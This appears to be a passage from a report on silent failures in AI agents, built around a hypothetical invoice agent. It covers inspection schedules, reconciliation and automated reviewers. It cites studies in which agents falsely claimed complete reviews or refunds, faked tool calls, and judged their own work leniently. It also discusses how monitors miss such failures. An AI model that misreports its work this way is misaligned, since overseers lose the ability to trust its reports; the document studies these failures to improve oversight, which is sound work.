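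Wu also asked whether the governance checks could have caught the first 15 incidents in advance:

| Question | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Would the earlier checks have fully caught it? | 0 |
| Would they have given a partial warning? | 2 |
| Did they miss it because nobody had considered that kind of problem? | 12 |
| Would the checks added since then block at least half of it? | 13 |

Wu concludes that such an audit prevents old failures from returning but doesn't predict new ones. The 13 out of 15 figure supports the first half, although it is the developers' own assessment and includes partial protection. That none of the 15 were caught in advance is weaker evidence for the second half than it looks, because a problem the checks had caught would not have become a silent incident and been counted. Wu makes this point about the unit tests but not about the governance checks. It is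 unclear how many other failures the checks prevented.

The study also leaves out any failure that was still undetected when it ended. It covers one system with one operator for eight weeks, so its percentages are not suitable as forecasts for a company. Claude, which helped build the system, also co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the paper under the author's supervision. Anyone can check the dates and the number of tests in the project's public files. The explanations of each failure's cause are harder to verify, and because Claude is good at writing coherent stories, it may have made some of them neater than the evidence supports.

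### The same pattern in other systems

Studies of other systems have also found silent failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents). It confirmed 170 silent failures in which the agents' code passed its tests but did not meet security requirements. The tasks came from two collections that focus on security, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents would make mistakes in other work, such as handling invoices.

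The tools that agents depend on can also fail silently. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such failures in 15 real APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from each other. For example, an agent might ask a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions and receive a wrong number with no error message. In tests with such faults, an agent without protection gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time.

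Warning the agent helped little. The agent still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs where the software told it that a consistency check had failed. In another version, a second model saw the results of the check and judged whether the answer was reliable. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the number in 77.4% of the runs the second model flagged.

A warning that only the agent receives is therefore a poor substitute for an alarm. If the supplier database returned last year's discount rate, the invoice agent might read a warning about it and still queue the payment. In the paper, the surrounding software decides what happens to a suspect result, which made the outcome depend much less on the model. The invoice company could do the same by having the payment system hold any invoice whose discount fails a check, whatever the agent concludes.

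### The drinks maker that produced too much

A system can fail silently without any part breaking. DigitalToday, summarising a CNBC report, describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise the company's new holiday labels. The system kept ordering more production, and the company ended up with hundreds of thousands of excess units. The summary doesn't give the manufacturer's name or the length of time involved, so the case is best treated as an illustration. CNBC's report dates from around the start of March 2026, when Market Realist also covered it in *Expert warns AI’s biggest issue isn’t the mass layoffs* (2026).

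The summary doesn't explain how an unfamiliar label led to more orders, but a simple stock rule would be enough. Suppose a system aims to keep 60,000 cans in the warehouse and the company sells 10,000 a day. Every evening the system counts the cans it recognises and orders enough to get back to 60,000, normally 10,000 cans. Once all the cans have the new label, the system counts zero and orders 60,000. It orders another 60,000 the next day because it can't recognise those cans either. The surplus grows by 50,000 cans a day and reaches 400,000 after eight days.

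On this account, the camera reports the cans it can identify, the stock rule orders more when the count is low, and the factory fills the orders on time. A dashboard that used the same count would show low stock and a prompt response. The new label is the trigger, and the rule that allows unlimited orders is the amplifier. The concealer is the count, which is the same for an empty shelf and a shelf of unfamiliar cans. The blocked diagnostic tools on the Mac had the same weakness, since they gave an empty result both when there was nothing to find and when they lacked permission.

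Huang and colleagues describe a similar loop in Azure's storage service. Because of a reporting error, the service did not detect that one server was short of space and kept sending it data until it crashed. The server restarted, received more data and crashed again. When the service finally took it out of use, the extra load fell on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way. The automatic correction did more harm than doing nothing would have, because it was based on a wrong measurement.

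Market Realist quotes Noe Ramos, who manages AI operations at the software company Agiloft, as saying that such errors can take time to notice because nothing crashes. She gave no figures, but the drinks maker is a good example. Its surplus of several hundred thousand cans took up a lot of floor space, so someone in the warehouse was bound to notice eventually, whereas the invoice agent's overpayments leave no comparable physical sign.

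## How long failures stay hidden and what the delay costs

Nothing in the invoice agent's daily routine reveals the discount error, so it lasts until somebody looks for it. If a clerk compares payments with the suppliers' contracts at regular intervals, the length of the interval largely determines how long an error lasts and how much it costs.

### Half an interval on average

An error that begins just after an inspection lasts for almost the whole interval, while one that begins just before the next inspection lasts hardly any time. If errors are equally likely to begin on any day, and every inspection finds whatever is wrong, then for an interval of T days

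mean detection delay = T ÷ 2

With an inspection every 30 days, a misread discount lasts 15 days on average and costs £1,800.

Engineers use this rule for safety equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a valve that must close when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. A stuck valve looks the same as a working one until it is needed, so plant operators run periodic proof tests. Green and Bell (2017) explain in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* that a fault occurs, on average, halfway through the interval T between tests and therefore takes T/2 to detect. Multiplying this delay by the fault rate gives the chance that the equipment is broken when an emergency comes. In their example, with 1.6 dangerous faults per million hours, the chance is 0.7% with yearly tests and 7% with a test every ten years. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the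 UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the same formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

A stuck valve does no harm unless there is an emergency, but the invoice agent's error costs money from the first day.

### The cheapest interval

Inspecting often takes up staff time, and inspecting rarely lets errors run. Let c be the cost of an inspection, λ the number of new faults per day and h the daily loss from each fault. Then

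cost per day = c ÷ T + λhT ÷ 2

The first term is the cost of inspections and the second is the loss from errors. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, so the cheapest interval is

T = √(2c ÷ (λh))

Suppose an inspection costs £300. The company expects four misread discounts a year, so λ is 4/365, and each costs it £120 a day until an inspection finds it. The cheapest interval between inspections is √456, or about 21 days. At that interval, the company would spend about £5,200 a year on inspections and lose about £5,000 to errors. The two amounts are equal at the exact optimum, so a company that already inspects its agent should do so more often if errors cost it far more than inspections do.

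A wrong guess about the fault rate does limited damage because the best interval varies only with the square root of that rate. If there are really 16 faults a year, the best interval is about 11 days, and a company that keeps to 21 days pays only 25% more than it needs to. The time it takes to correct the agent doesn't affect the best interval, because it adds the same amount to the cost of every fault, however quickly the clerk finds it.

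Inspecting every 21 days costs £10,250 a year, including the remaining losses. The company's earlier estimate of £14,400 for the discount error assumed that there were no inspections and that somebody would notice after 30 days. If people usually noticed within 20 days, regular inspections would cost more than waiting.

### When inspections miss the error

A clerk who reads only some of the invoices may not see one with the wrong discount. Let s be the probability that an inspection finds a fault that is present. The fault waits T/2 on average for its first inspection. It then survives an average of 1/s − 1 inspections, each of which adds another T days, so

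mean detection delay = T ÷ 2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

If s is 30%, the 21-day interval gives a mean delay of about 60 days instead of 10.5. To find the new cheapest interval, replace the 1/2 in the cost formula with 1/s − 1/2:

T = √(c ÷ (λh(1/s − 1/2)))

This gives an interval of about 9 days. The yearly cost is £24,400, compared with £33,800 if the company keeps inspecting every 21 days. Improving the inspection would be better still. An inspection that found every fault would be worth up to £1,700 each time, because at that price its cheapest schedule would cost as much per year as the cheapest schedule of £300 inspections that find 30% of faults.

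All this depends on each inspection having a fresh chance of finding the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, define a test's coverage in a way that fits s, as the probability that it reveals a fault that is present. But safety engineers usually calculate with coverage as a fixed share of faults, and assume that the test misses the rest every time. In the formula given by Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, the remaining faults wait for a full overhaul, which takes place at a much longer interval T₂:

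mean detection delay = s × T/2 + (1 − s) × T₂/2

In HSE's example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous faults a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The chance that the valve fails when needed is 3.2%. A partial test every three months detects a little over half of the faults and lowers this chance to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests couldn't lower it below 1.4%, because the other faults would still go undetected until the shutdown.

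The two kinds of miss lead to opposite advice for the invoice agent. The table assumes that inspections find 30% of faults. The second column also assumes that a year-end audit finds the rest.

| | Each inspection misses at random | Every inspection misses the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, inspecting every 21 days | 60 days | 131 days |
| Mean delay, inspecting every day | 3 days | 128 days |
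| Cheapest interval | 9 days | 39 days |

If inspections miss faults at random, the company should inspect more often. If they always miss the same faults, it should inspect less often and spend the money on a different kind of inspection, since this one can't detect 70% of the faults. A clerk who checks a new random sample of invoices each time is closer to the first column. A clerk who compares payments with the agent's written instructions belongs in the second column if those instructions are wrong, because the check will miss the same errors every time.

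### Losses that grow, and losses that come on a date

So far, every day of delay has cost the same £120. The daily loss can grow if later work relies on a wrong record. Suppose the agent saves a misread discount in the supplier records and more payments rely on it each day, so the daily loss rises by £12 a day. After 10 days, the error has cost £600, half as much as a constant £120 a day would have. After 100 days, it has cost £60,000, five times as much as the constant loss.

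If the daily loss grows by g each day, the total after d days is gd²/2. With inspections that find everything, this averages gT²/6 per fault, and the same method as before gives

T = ∛(3c ÷ (λg))

| Loss | Mean loss per fault if inspections every 21 days find all faults | The same if they find 30% | Cheapest interval for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| £120 every day | £1,260 | £7,140 | 21 and 9 days |
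| Grows by £12 a day | £882 | £42,000 | 19 and 5 days |

The growing loss hardly changes the schedule when inspections are reliable. Unreliable inspections raise the mean loss to 48 times its level with reliable ones if the loss grows, but to less than 6 times if it is constant. Most of the damage comes from the few faults that escape many inspections in a row. About one in six faults escapes the first five inspections, and by then it has cost tens of thousands of pounds. A company facing a growing loss therefore needs to know how long the worst delays are, and it can learn little about them from an average.

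A wrong ledger entry costs nothing in tax if the company corrects it before filing its tax return, but may bring a penalty afterwards. Suppose the company files every 91 days and needs five days to correct the figures. A single inspection five days before the deadline, if it finds every existing error, misses only the 5.5% of errors that begin in the last five days. Inspections every 21 days, scheduled without regard to the deadline, would miss 17%, because the last one that leaves enough time for corrections comes an average of 15.5 days before filing. They would also cost more than four times as much.

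The date of the inspection matters more here than the interval between inspections, but one inspection is enough only if it is reliable. If each inspection has an independent 30% chance of finding an existing error, the company needs seven before the deadline to bring the chance of missing that error below 10%.

Some deadlines for detecting a failure run from the day it began. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates network break-ins, reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that intrusions with a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average before detection, while companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days. Once the earliest logs are gone, a company may never learn how the intruder got in. It may also have to assume, and tell its customers, that the intruder took everything within reach. Finding the intrusion on day 80 instead of day 100 could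 therefore matter far more than finding it on day 300 instead of day 320.

### How long frauds last

Investigators have measured how long people's frauds stay hidden, but no comparable body of data exists for the mistakes of AI agents. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months. Billing schemes, which use false or inflated invoices, lasted a median of 14 months and cost $90,000.

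| Duration | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Dividing each loss by the midpoint of its duration range gives a fairly constant loss of $8,000 to $10,500 a month for frauds that lasted from seven months to four years. For frauds that lasted into a fifth year, the figure rises to almost $15,000, which looks like growth.

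But the rows contain different frauds, so they don't show how any one fraud developed. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees, and cost about three times as much per month, so some of the rise in the later rows is probably due to who committed the frauds. The same caution applies to ACFE's statement that each further month of fraud costs $9,400. In its breakdowns by type of fraud and perpetrator, the monthly figure is the median loss divided by the median duration, which may differ a good deal from the cost of one more month.

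Frauds found through account reconciliation (comparing two sets of records) had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 7 months for those found by automated monitoring and 18 months for those found by external auditors. If auditors came once a year and nobody else found anything, a median of 18 months would mean that each audit found about 38% of the frauds present. But other people find most frauds between audits, so the 38% figure is only a rough indication that audits miss a lot.

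Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that held surprise audits, against 16 months at those that didn't. The audits may not explain all of this association, because larger organisations are much more likely to have every control that ACFE asked about, including surprise audits.

ACFE asked each examiner it surveyed to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Large frauds tend to last longer, so the typical discovered fraud probably lasts less than 12 months.

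Fraud is an imperfect guide to an agent's mistakes, which may be easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, whereas the invoice agent hides nothing and anyone can check its wrong payments in the ledger. However, 43% of the frauds came to light through a tip, usually from another employee, and 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one warning sign in their behaviour. ACFE counts refusing to take holidays among these signs, but that can't help identify a faulty agent because no agent takes holidays.

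### How long intruders go unnoticed

Intrusions into computer networks stay hidden for much less time than frauds. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false pretences.

The 14-day figure is a weaker measure of how well companies detect intrusions than it seems, because some attackers reveal themselves. In 14% of all cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. The 122-day figure covers intruders with no reason to reveal themselves, so it is a closer comparison for a company whose agent makes unnoticed mistakes, although those intruders also worked at staying hidden.

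It is also unclear whether detection got worse in 2025. Mandiant's announcement of *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the longer median to attackers getting better at evading defences, while the report itself points to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A larger share of such long-running cases would raise the median even if every type of intrusion were as easy to find as before.

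### Failures missing from the records

A failure enters the records only when somebody finds it, so recorded delays leave out failures that are still hidden, including many of those hidden the longest.

Suppose a company starts using agents on 1 January, and two failures begin on the first day of every month. One always takes a month to find and the other ten months, so the true mean delay is 5.5 months. On the following 1 January, the company looks at its records:

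| | Take 1 month to find | Take 10 months to find |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that have begun | 12 | 12 |
| Failures in the records | 12 | 3 |

The recorded mean is (12 × 1 + 3 × 10) ÷ 15 = 2.8 months, about half the true figure. Nine failures are still running without anyone at the company knowing.

Data on how long failures stay hidden leave out the failures that no one has found yet, a problem epidemiologists call right truncation. It arises when they estimate how long people take to develop symptoms after infection during an outbreak, because people who will fall ill later are not yet in the data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes it from right censoring, in which researchers know that a case has begun but not when it ended. A company can count a censored case, such as a failure it has found but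 not yet dated, but it can't count failures it hasn't found.

The bias gets worse while an outbreak is growing, because more of the cases are recent, and only the recent cases with short delays have had time to appear. The same thing happens at companies that are adding agents quickly. Wu's 60-day silence occurred in an assistant that had been running for only about three months, so a year-long silence could not have appeared in that study, however common such silences are.

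This problem affects the fraud data less, because ACFE selected cases by when examiners investigated them, and a fraud could have begun many years earlier. The data mainly leave out frauds that nobody ever discovers. Mandiant likewise sees only intrusions that somebody has noticed. If old logs are gone, its investigators may also date the start of an intrusion too late, which would make the delay look shorter than it was.

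One remedy is to group failures by when they began and use only the groups that are old enough. In the example, all six failures that began between January and March are in the records, and their mean delay is the correct 5.5 months. The company can then estimate what is missing from the later groups:

hidden failures = failures found ÷ chance of being found by now − failures found

The records contain nine failures that began between April and December. Judging by the older groups, a failure from those months has a 50% chance of having been found, so about nine more are still hidden (9 ÷ 0.5 − 9 = 9). *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2018) develops a fuller version of this method that accounts for the longest observable delay for each starting date.

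The estimate assumes that recent failures are about as hard to find as old ones, which may not be true if the company has changed its AI model or inspection method. The 2018 model also assumes that every event is eventually found. A company with one year of records can't check this, and if some of its agents' failures would never be found, the estimate of nine hidden failures is a minimum.

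## Checks that can reveal an unreported failure

Inspecting the invoice agent more often helps only if the inspection can find the discount error. A check can reveal a silent failure only if some of its evidence did not pass through the part that failed. A check that relies only on the agent's daily summary doesn't meet this condition, because the agent that misreads the discount also writes the summary.

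Auditors follow a similar rule. *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Under the standard, asking the staff is not enough to establish that a control works, and more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for poor quality. So a manager who has read ninety daily summaries knows little more about the discounts than they did after reading the first.

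### An agent's word that it has finished

For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 12 models review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. They checked the tool-call records to see which files each agent had opened. Although a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower for a short task like processing an invoice.

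The collections also contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen every line needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while those that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where an agent may announce a refund that the database doesn't contain. Such false claims of success made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The customer's checks may explain the difference, but the telecom figure comes from 15 cases in one field, and Advani doesn't claim that the checks caused it.

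If the agent can't alter it, a record of tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own account because other software writes it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Even an accurate record would show only what the invoice agent paid, not what it should have paid.

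### Comparing the ledger with outside records

Reconciling two records means explaining every difference between them. *Supplier statement reconciliations*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, describes how a company does this with its suppliers' statements, which list invoices, credit notes, payments received and the balance owed. In the guide's example, a customer has recorded an invoice as $174 and the supplier has recorded it as $498. Before 20% tax, these amounts are $145 and $415, so somebody probably swapped two digits. If the balances agree once the clerk corrects the entry, another error is unlikely.

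Some differences are not errors at all. A $100 cheque in the post appears in the customer's records before it appears in the supplier's.

Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice for £1,200 under a contract that gives a 10% discount, but deducts only 5%. It pays £1,140 instead of £1,080. Whether a clerk notices depends on the record used for the comparison:

| Error | Bank statement | Supplier statement | Contract |
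|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount, and the supplier's books show the right price | Agrees with the ledger | Shows a £60 credit | Shows the wrong amount |
| Wrong discount, and the supplier accepts whatever customers deduct | Agrees with the ledger | Agrees with the ledger | Shows the wrong amount |
| Right amount paid to a stranger | Total agrees with the ledger | Shows the invoice as unpaid | Amount agrees |
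| Ledger says paid, but no money left the bank | Payment is missing | Shows the invoice as unpaid | Amount agrees |

An independent source is therefore necessary but not always enough. The bank has no reason to know about the discount, so its statement confirms the wrong payment. The payment to a stranger is also easy to overlook, because an unpaid invoice on a supplier's statement looks at first like a payment in transit. The clerk needs a time limit, say five working days, after which somebody calls the supplier.

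The statements must also reach the clerk unchanged. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that came from an outside source, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test whether the company modified it, or to test the controls that prevent this. If suppliers email their statements to the mailbox that the agent reads and sorts, the agent handles the statements before anyone compares them with its work. Using a separate mailbox that the agent can't open would avoid this.

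### Rules that must hold and signals that must arrive

A program can check every payment against rules that should always hold, for example that no payment exceeds its invoice. This check is easy to run, but the payment of £1,140 passes because it is below the invoice amount of £1,200. A rule that calculates the correct discount would catch the error if it used a table that a clerk keeps from the contracts. If it used the supplier records, which the agent writes, the payment might still pass because the records could contain the same mistake.

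Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a rule that checks whether each tool's result has a form that the tool can return. The rule caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey deliberately corrupted the information the agent received, nearly always within one step, and raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. A wrong value in the right format would pass this check, and Dubey concludes that catching plausible wrong values requires an external reference.

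Other failures leave no faulty output to inspect. If the agent stops halfway through the mailbox, every payment it made may be correct. An alarm that goes off unless a particular message arrives on time can catch this, even if a crash has disabled the usual error reports. The message should be one that only finished work can produce, so the bank's confirmation of the day's payments is better than a note from the agent that it has finished. Comparing the mail server's count of incoming invoices with the number of ledger entries would show whether the agent skipped any.

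Such simple tests are useful because an omission is hard to see in the agent's behaviour. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that a run with a missing step looks like ordinary text and tool use, and therefore tests a detector that compares each step with successful runs. In Dubey's experiments, a completion check caught all seven runs that had stopped silently. The monitors that watched the agent's behaviour caught only one of three runs in which the agent had invented results.

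### Planting known errors

A check that has found nothing may be working well or not working at all. To tell these apart, the company can plant seeded errors, known mistakes that it puts in the agent's output on purpose, and count how many the check finds. Wu recommends this kind of sabotage for every safeguard. The results also give an estimate of how many real errors the check is missing:

share recognised = seeded errors found ÷ seeded errors planted

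real errors present = real errors found ÷ share recognised

If reviewers find 6 of 20 seeded errors, they catch about 30% of errors. If they also find 3 real errors, the invoices they reviewed probably contained about 10 real errors. The 30% is rough because it is based on only 20 seeded errors, and the true share they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. That uncertainty alone would put the number of real errors between about 6 and 25.

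The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to recognise as real ones. An obvious seeded error, such as a payment of £9,999,999, would overstate how well a reviewer catches genuine errors. Smyth and colleagues validated each planted defect by checking that a model reported it when given only the relevant files and stopped reporting it once they had removed the defect. The company could do the same by giving a clerk the altered payment with its contract, then the correct payment, and checking that the clerk flags only the altered one.

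A seeded error can test the agent or the reviewers, depending on where it is placed. Putting an invoice with an unusual discount in the mailbox tests the agent, while putting a wrong amount in the payment queue tests the reviewers. In both cases, someone outside the review needs a list of the seeded errors and a way to block them before the payments go to the bank.

### How many invoices a person has to read

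Suppose a clerk compares 10 random invoices a day with the contracts and recognises every error. If the share of wrong invoices is p, the chance that n invoices contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At the agent's error rate of 1 in 200, n is 598. If the clerk recognises only 30% of errors, the rate of recognisable errors is 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015, and n rises to 1,996.

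| | Clerk recognises every error | Clerk recognises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices for a 95% chance of finding an error | 598 | 1,996 |
| Days at 10 invoices a day | 60 | 200 |
| Overpayments by then | £7,200 | £24,000 |

With luck it goes faster. A clerk who recognises every error has an even chance of finding one within 14 days.

A sample with no errors also puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the clerk checks n invoices and finds no errors, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10 days and 100 clean invoices, the company can say only that the rate is below 3%, so the agent could still be getting up to 12 invoices a day wrong. The company would need 600 clean invoices to show that the rate is below 1 in 200. If the clerk recognises only 30% of errors, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.3 × n), and 600 clean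 invoices show only that the rate is below 1.7%.

Choosing which invoices to check helps far more than reading faster. If 40 of the 400 daily invoices carry a discount and both wrong invoices are among them, the error rate in that group is 1 in 20. A clerk who checks ten random invoices from the group each day has a 95% chance of finding an error within 6 days. The agent misapplies one kind of discount every time, so a clerk who checks one invoice for each kind of discount would find the error on the first day. The clerk has to take the list of discounts from the contracts, because the agent may list the misread discount under the wrong heading.

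The PCAOB cautions that results from items an auditor picked for a particular feature don't apply to the whole population. If ten invoices picked for their discounts have no errors, that is no evidence about duplicate payments, so the company should also check a small random sample.

### Automated reviewers and their false alarms

A language model can read all 400 invoices every day. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct invoices. On a day with 2 errors and 398 correct invoices, it produces

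true alarms = 0.80 × 2 = 1.6

false alarms = 0.05 × 398 = 19.9

Only about 1 in 13 flagged invoices is wrong, so a clerk who investigates them all will spend most of the time on correct invoices and may start dismissing flags unread. The flags are still useful, because a flagged invoice is 15 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. For half of the flagged invoices to be wrong, the reviewer would have to flag no more than 0.4% of correct invoices.

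The number of alarms is also a misleading measure of the agent's error rate. The reviewer flags about 5.4% of invoices, nearly 11 times the true share of errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the habit of treating a model's verdicts as the truth, and includes the reviewer's own error rates in the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

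For the invoices, this gives (5.375% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 0.5%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were 4.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply an error rate of 1.2%. When errors are rare, the company has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely before it can use the correction.

In Advani's customer-service tests, language models did much worse than this hypothetical reviewer. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5, and none of the five models scored above 0.65 under any instructions, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work, and the best result came from removing that message.

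A simple classifier that looks at word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The table compares it with the best language model when each flags a fixed share of runs for a person to read:

| Runs flagged | Classifier: false successes caught | Classifier: alarms that are real | Language model: false successes caught | Language model: alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
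| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The classifier would do worse on invoices for two reasons. First, about 7% of the runs in its test were false successes, and at one setting half of its alarms were correct. If only 1 in 200 runs were bad, about 6% of its alarms would be correct at that setting, even if it told runs apart equally well. Second, it learned the vocabulary of its field, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Advani estimates that a new field needs 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind, but a company that hasn't detected a failure has no labelled examples of it. The discount error also isn't a false success in Advani's sense, because the agent did pay the invoice.

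The language models Advani tested dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be better judges, but they would still need the right evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) observes that what a judge sees depends on who built the check. An invoice reviewer without the contract can check the agent's arithmetic but cannot know that the discount should be 10%.

Some monitors cost less to run because they don't use language models. Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that monitors trained only on healthy runs caught 71% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, across 2,823 runs. But on naturally occurring failures, as opposed to ones Dubey had caused, the monitors' rankings were no better than chance until he recalibrated them. Detection is difficult partly because healthy runs vary. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes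 that an agent can take different steps on the same input, so an unusual run isn't necessarily a wrong one.

### The case for checking in real time

A supplier's statement at the end of the month can reveal a payment to a stranger but can't stop it. Partnership on AI argues for real-time failure detection, in which automated monitoring follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a person. This is most needed where the stakes are high, actions are hard to undo, and the agent can choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. Partnership on AI recommends several layers of checks, before, during and across the agent's steps, because no single check catches everything. An obvious place for one is the invoice agent's payment queue, where a clerk can still correct an amount.

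Partnership on AI concedes in its report that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. A year later, the report's lead author co-wrote *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), which compares agent monitoring with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail overall and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than those that do things like summarise meeting notes.

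Checking in two stages can reduce the computation and human review required. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations. Anthropic cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. For the invoices, a second reviewer with the contracts could examine the 21 or 22 daily alarms. If it also catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct invoices, the clerk receives about 1.3 true alarms and 1 false one a day. This assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the same invoices confuse both.

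Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions on agents, which some people prefer to monitoring, work only for failures somebody predicted. The invoice agent needs both restrictions and monitoring, because the cap on payments to changed bank accounts would not stop the £60 overpayments.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Auditors sometimes repeat a procedure themselves and compare the results, which the PCAOB calls reperformance. A company can do this by giving the same invoices to a second agent and investigating every disagreement. This catches random mistakes but probably not the discount error, because both agents would read the same ambiguous sentence.

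A second agent may make the same mistake even if it uses a different model. In one set of multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

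A model is more lenient when it reviews its own work in the same conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of code they had just written. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response that contained it, and 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. The extra leniency was greatest for broken code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, so starting a new conversation is an easy remedy.

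The bias was weak or absent when the work came from a person or another model. Testing this kind of self-review with errors planted by a clerk would therefore make it look better than it is.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, found a much smaller benefit from a new conversation, which was not statistically significant. The experiment used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the model that had written the work. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because it was unclear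 whether they were unedited model output, and could not fully verify the others.

More reviewers add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges based on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Their average accuracy was about 92%, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried as much information as two to two and a half independent judges, with almost no gain after the fifth.

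The three leading models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two of these models each miss 8% of errors, they would both miss about 5%, compared with 0.64% for two independent judges with the same miss rate. The second model would then catch less than half of the errors the first one missed.

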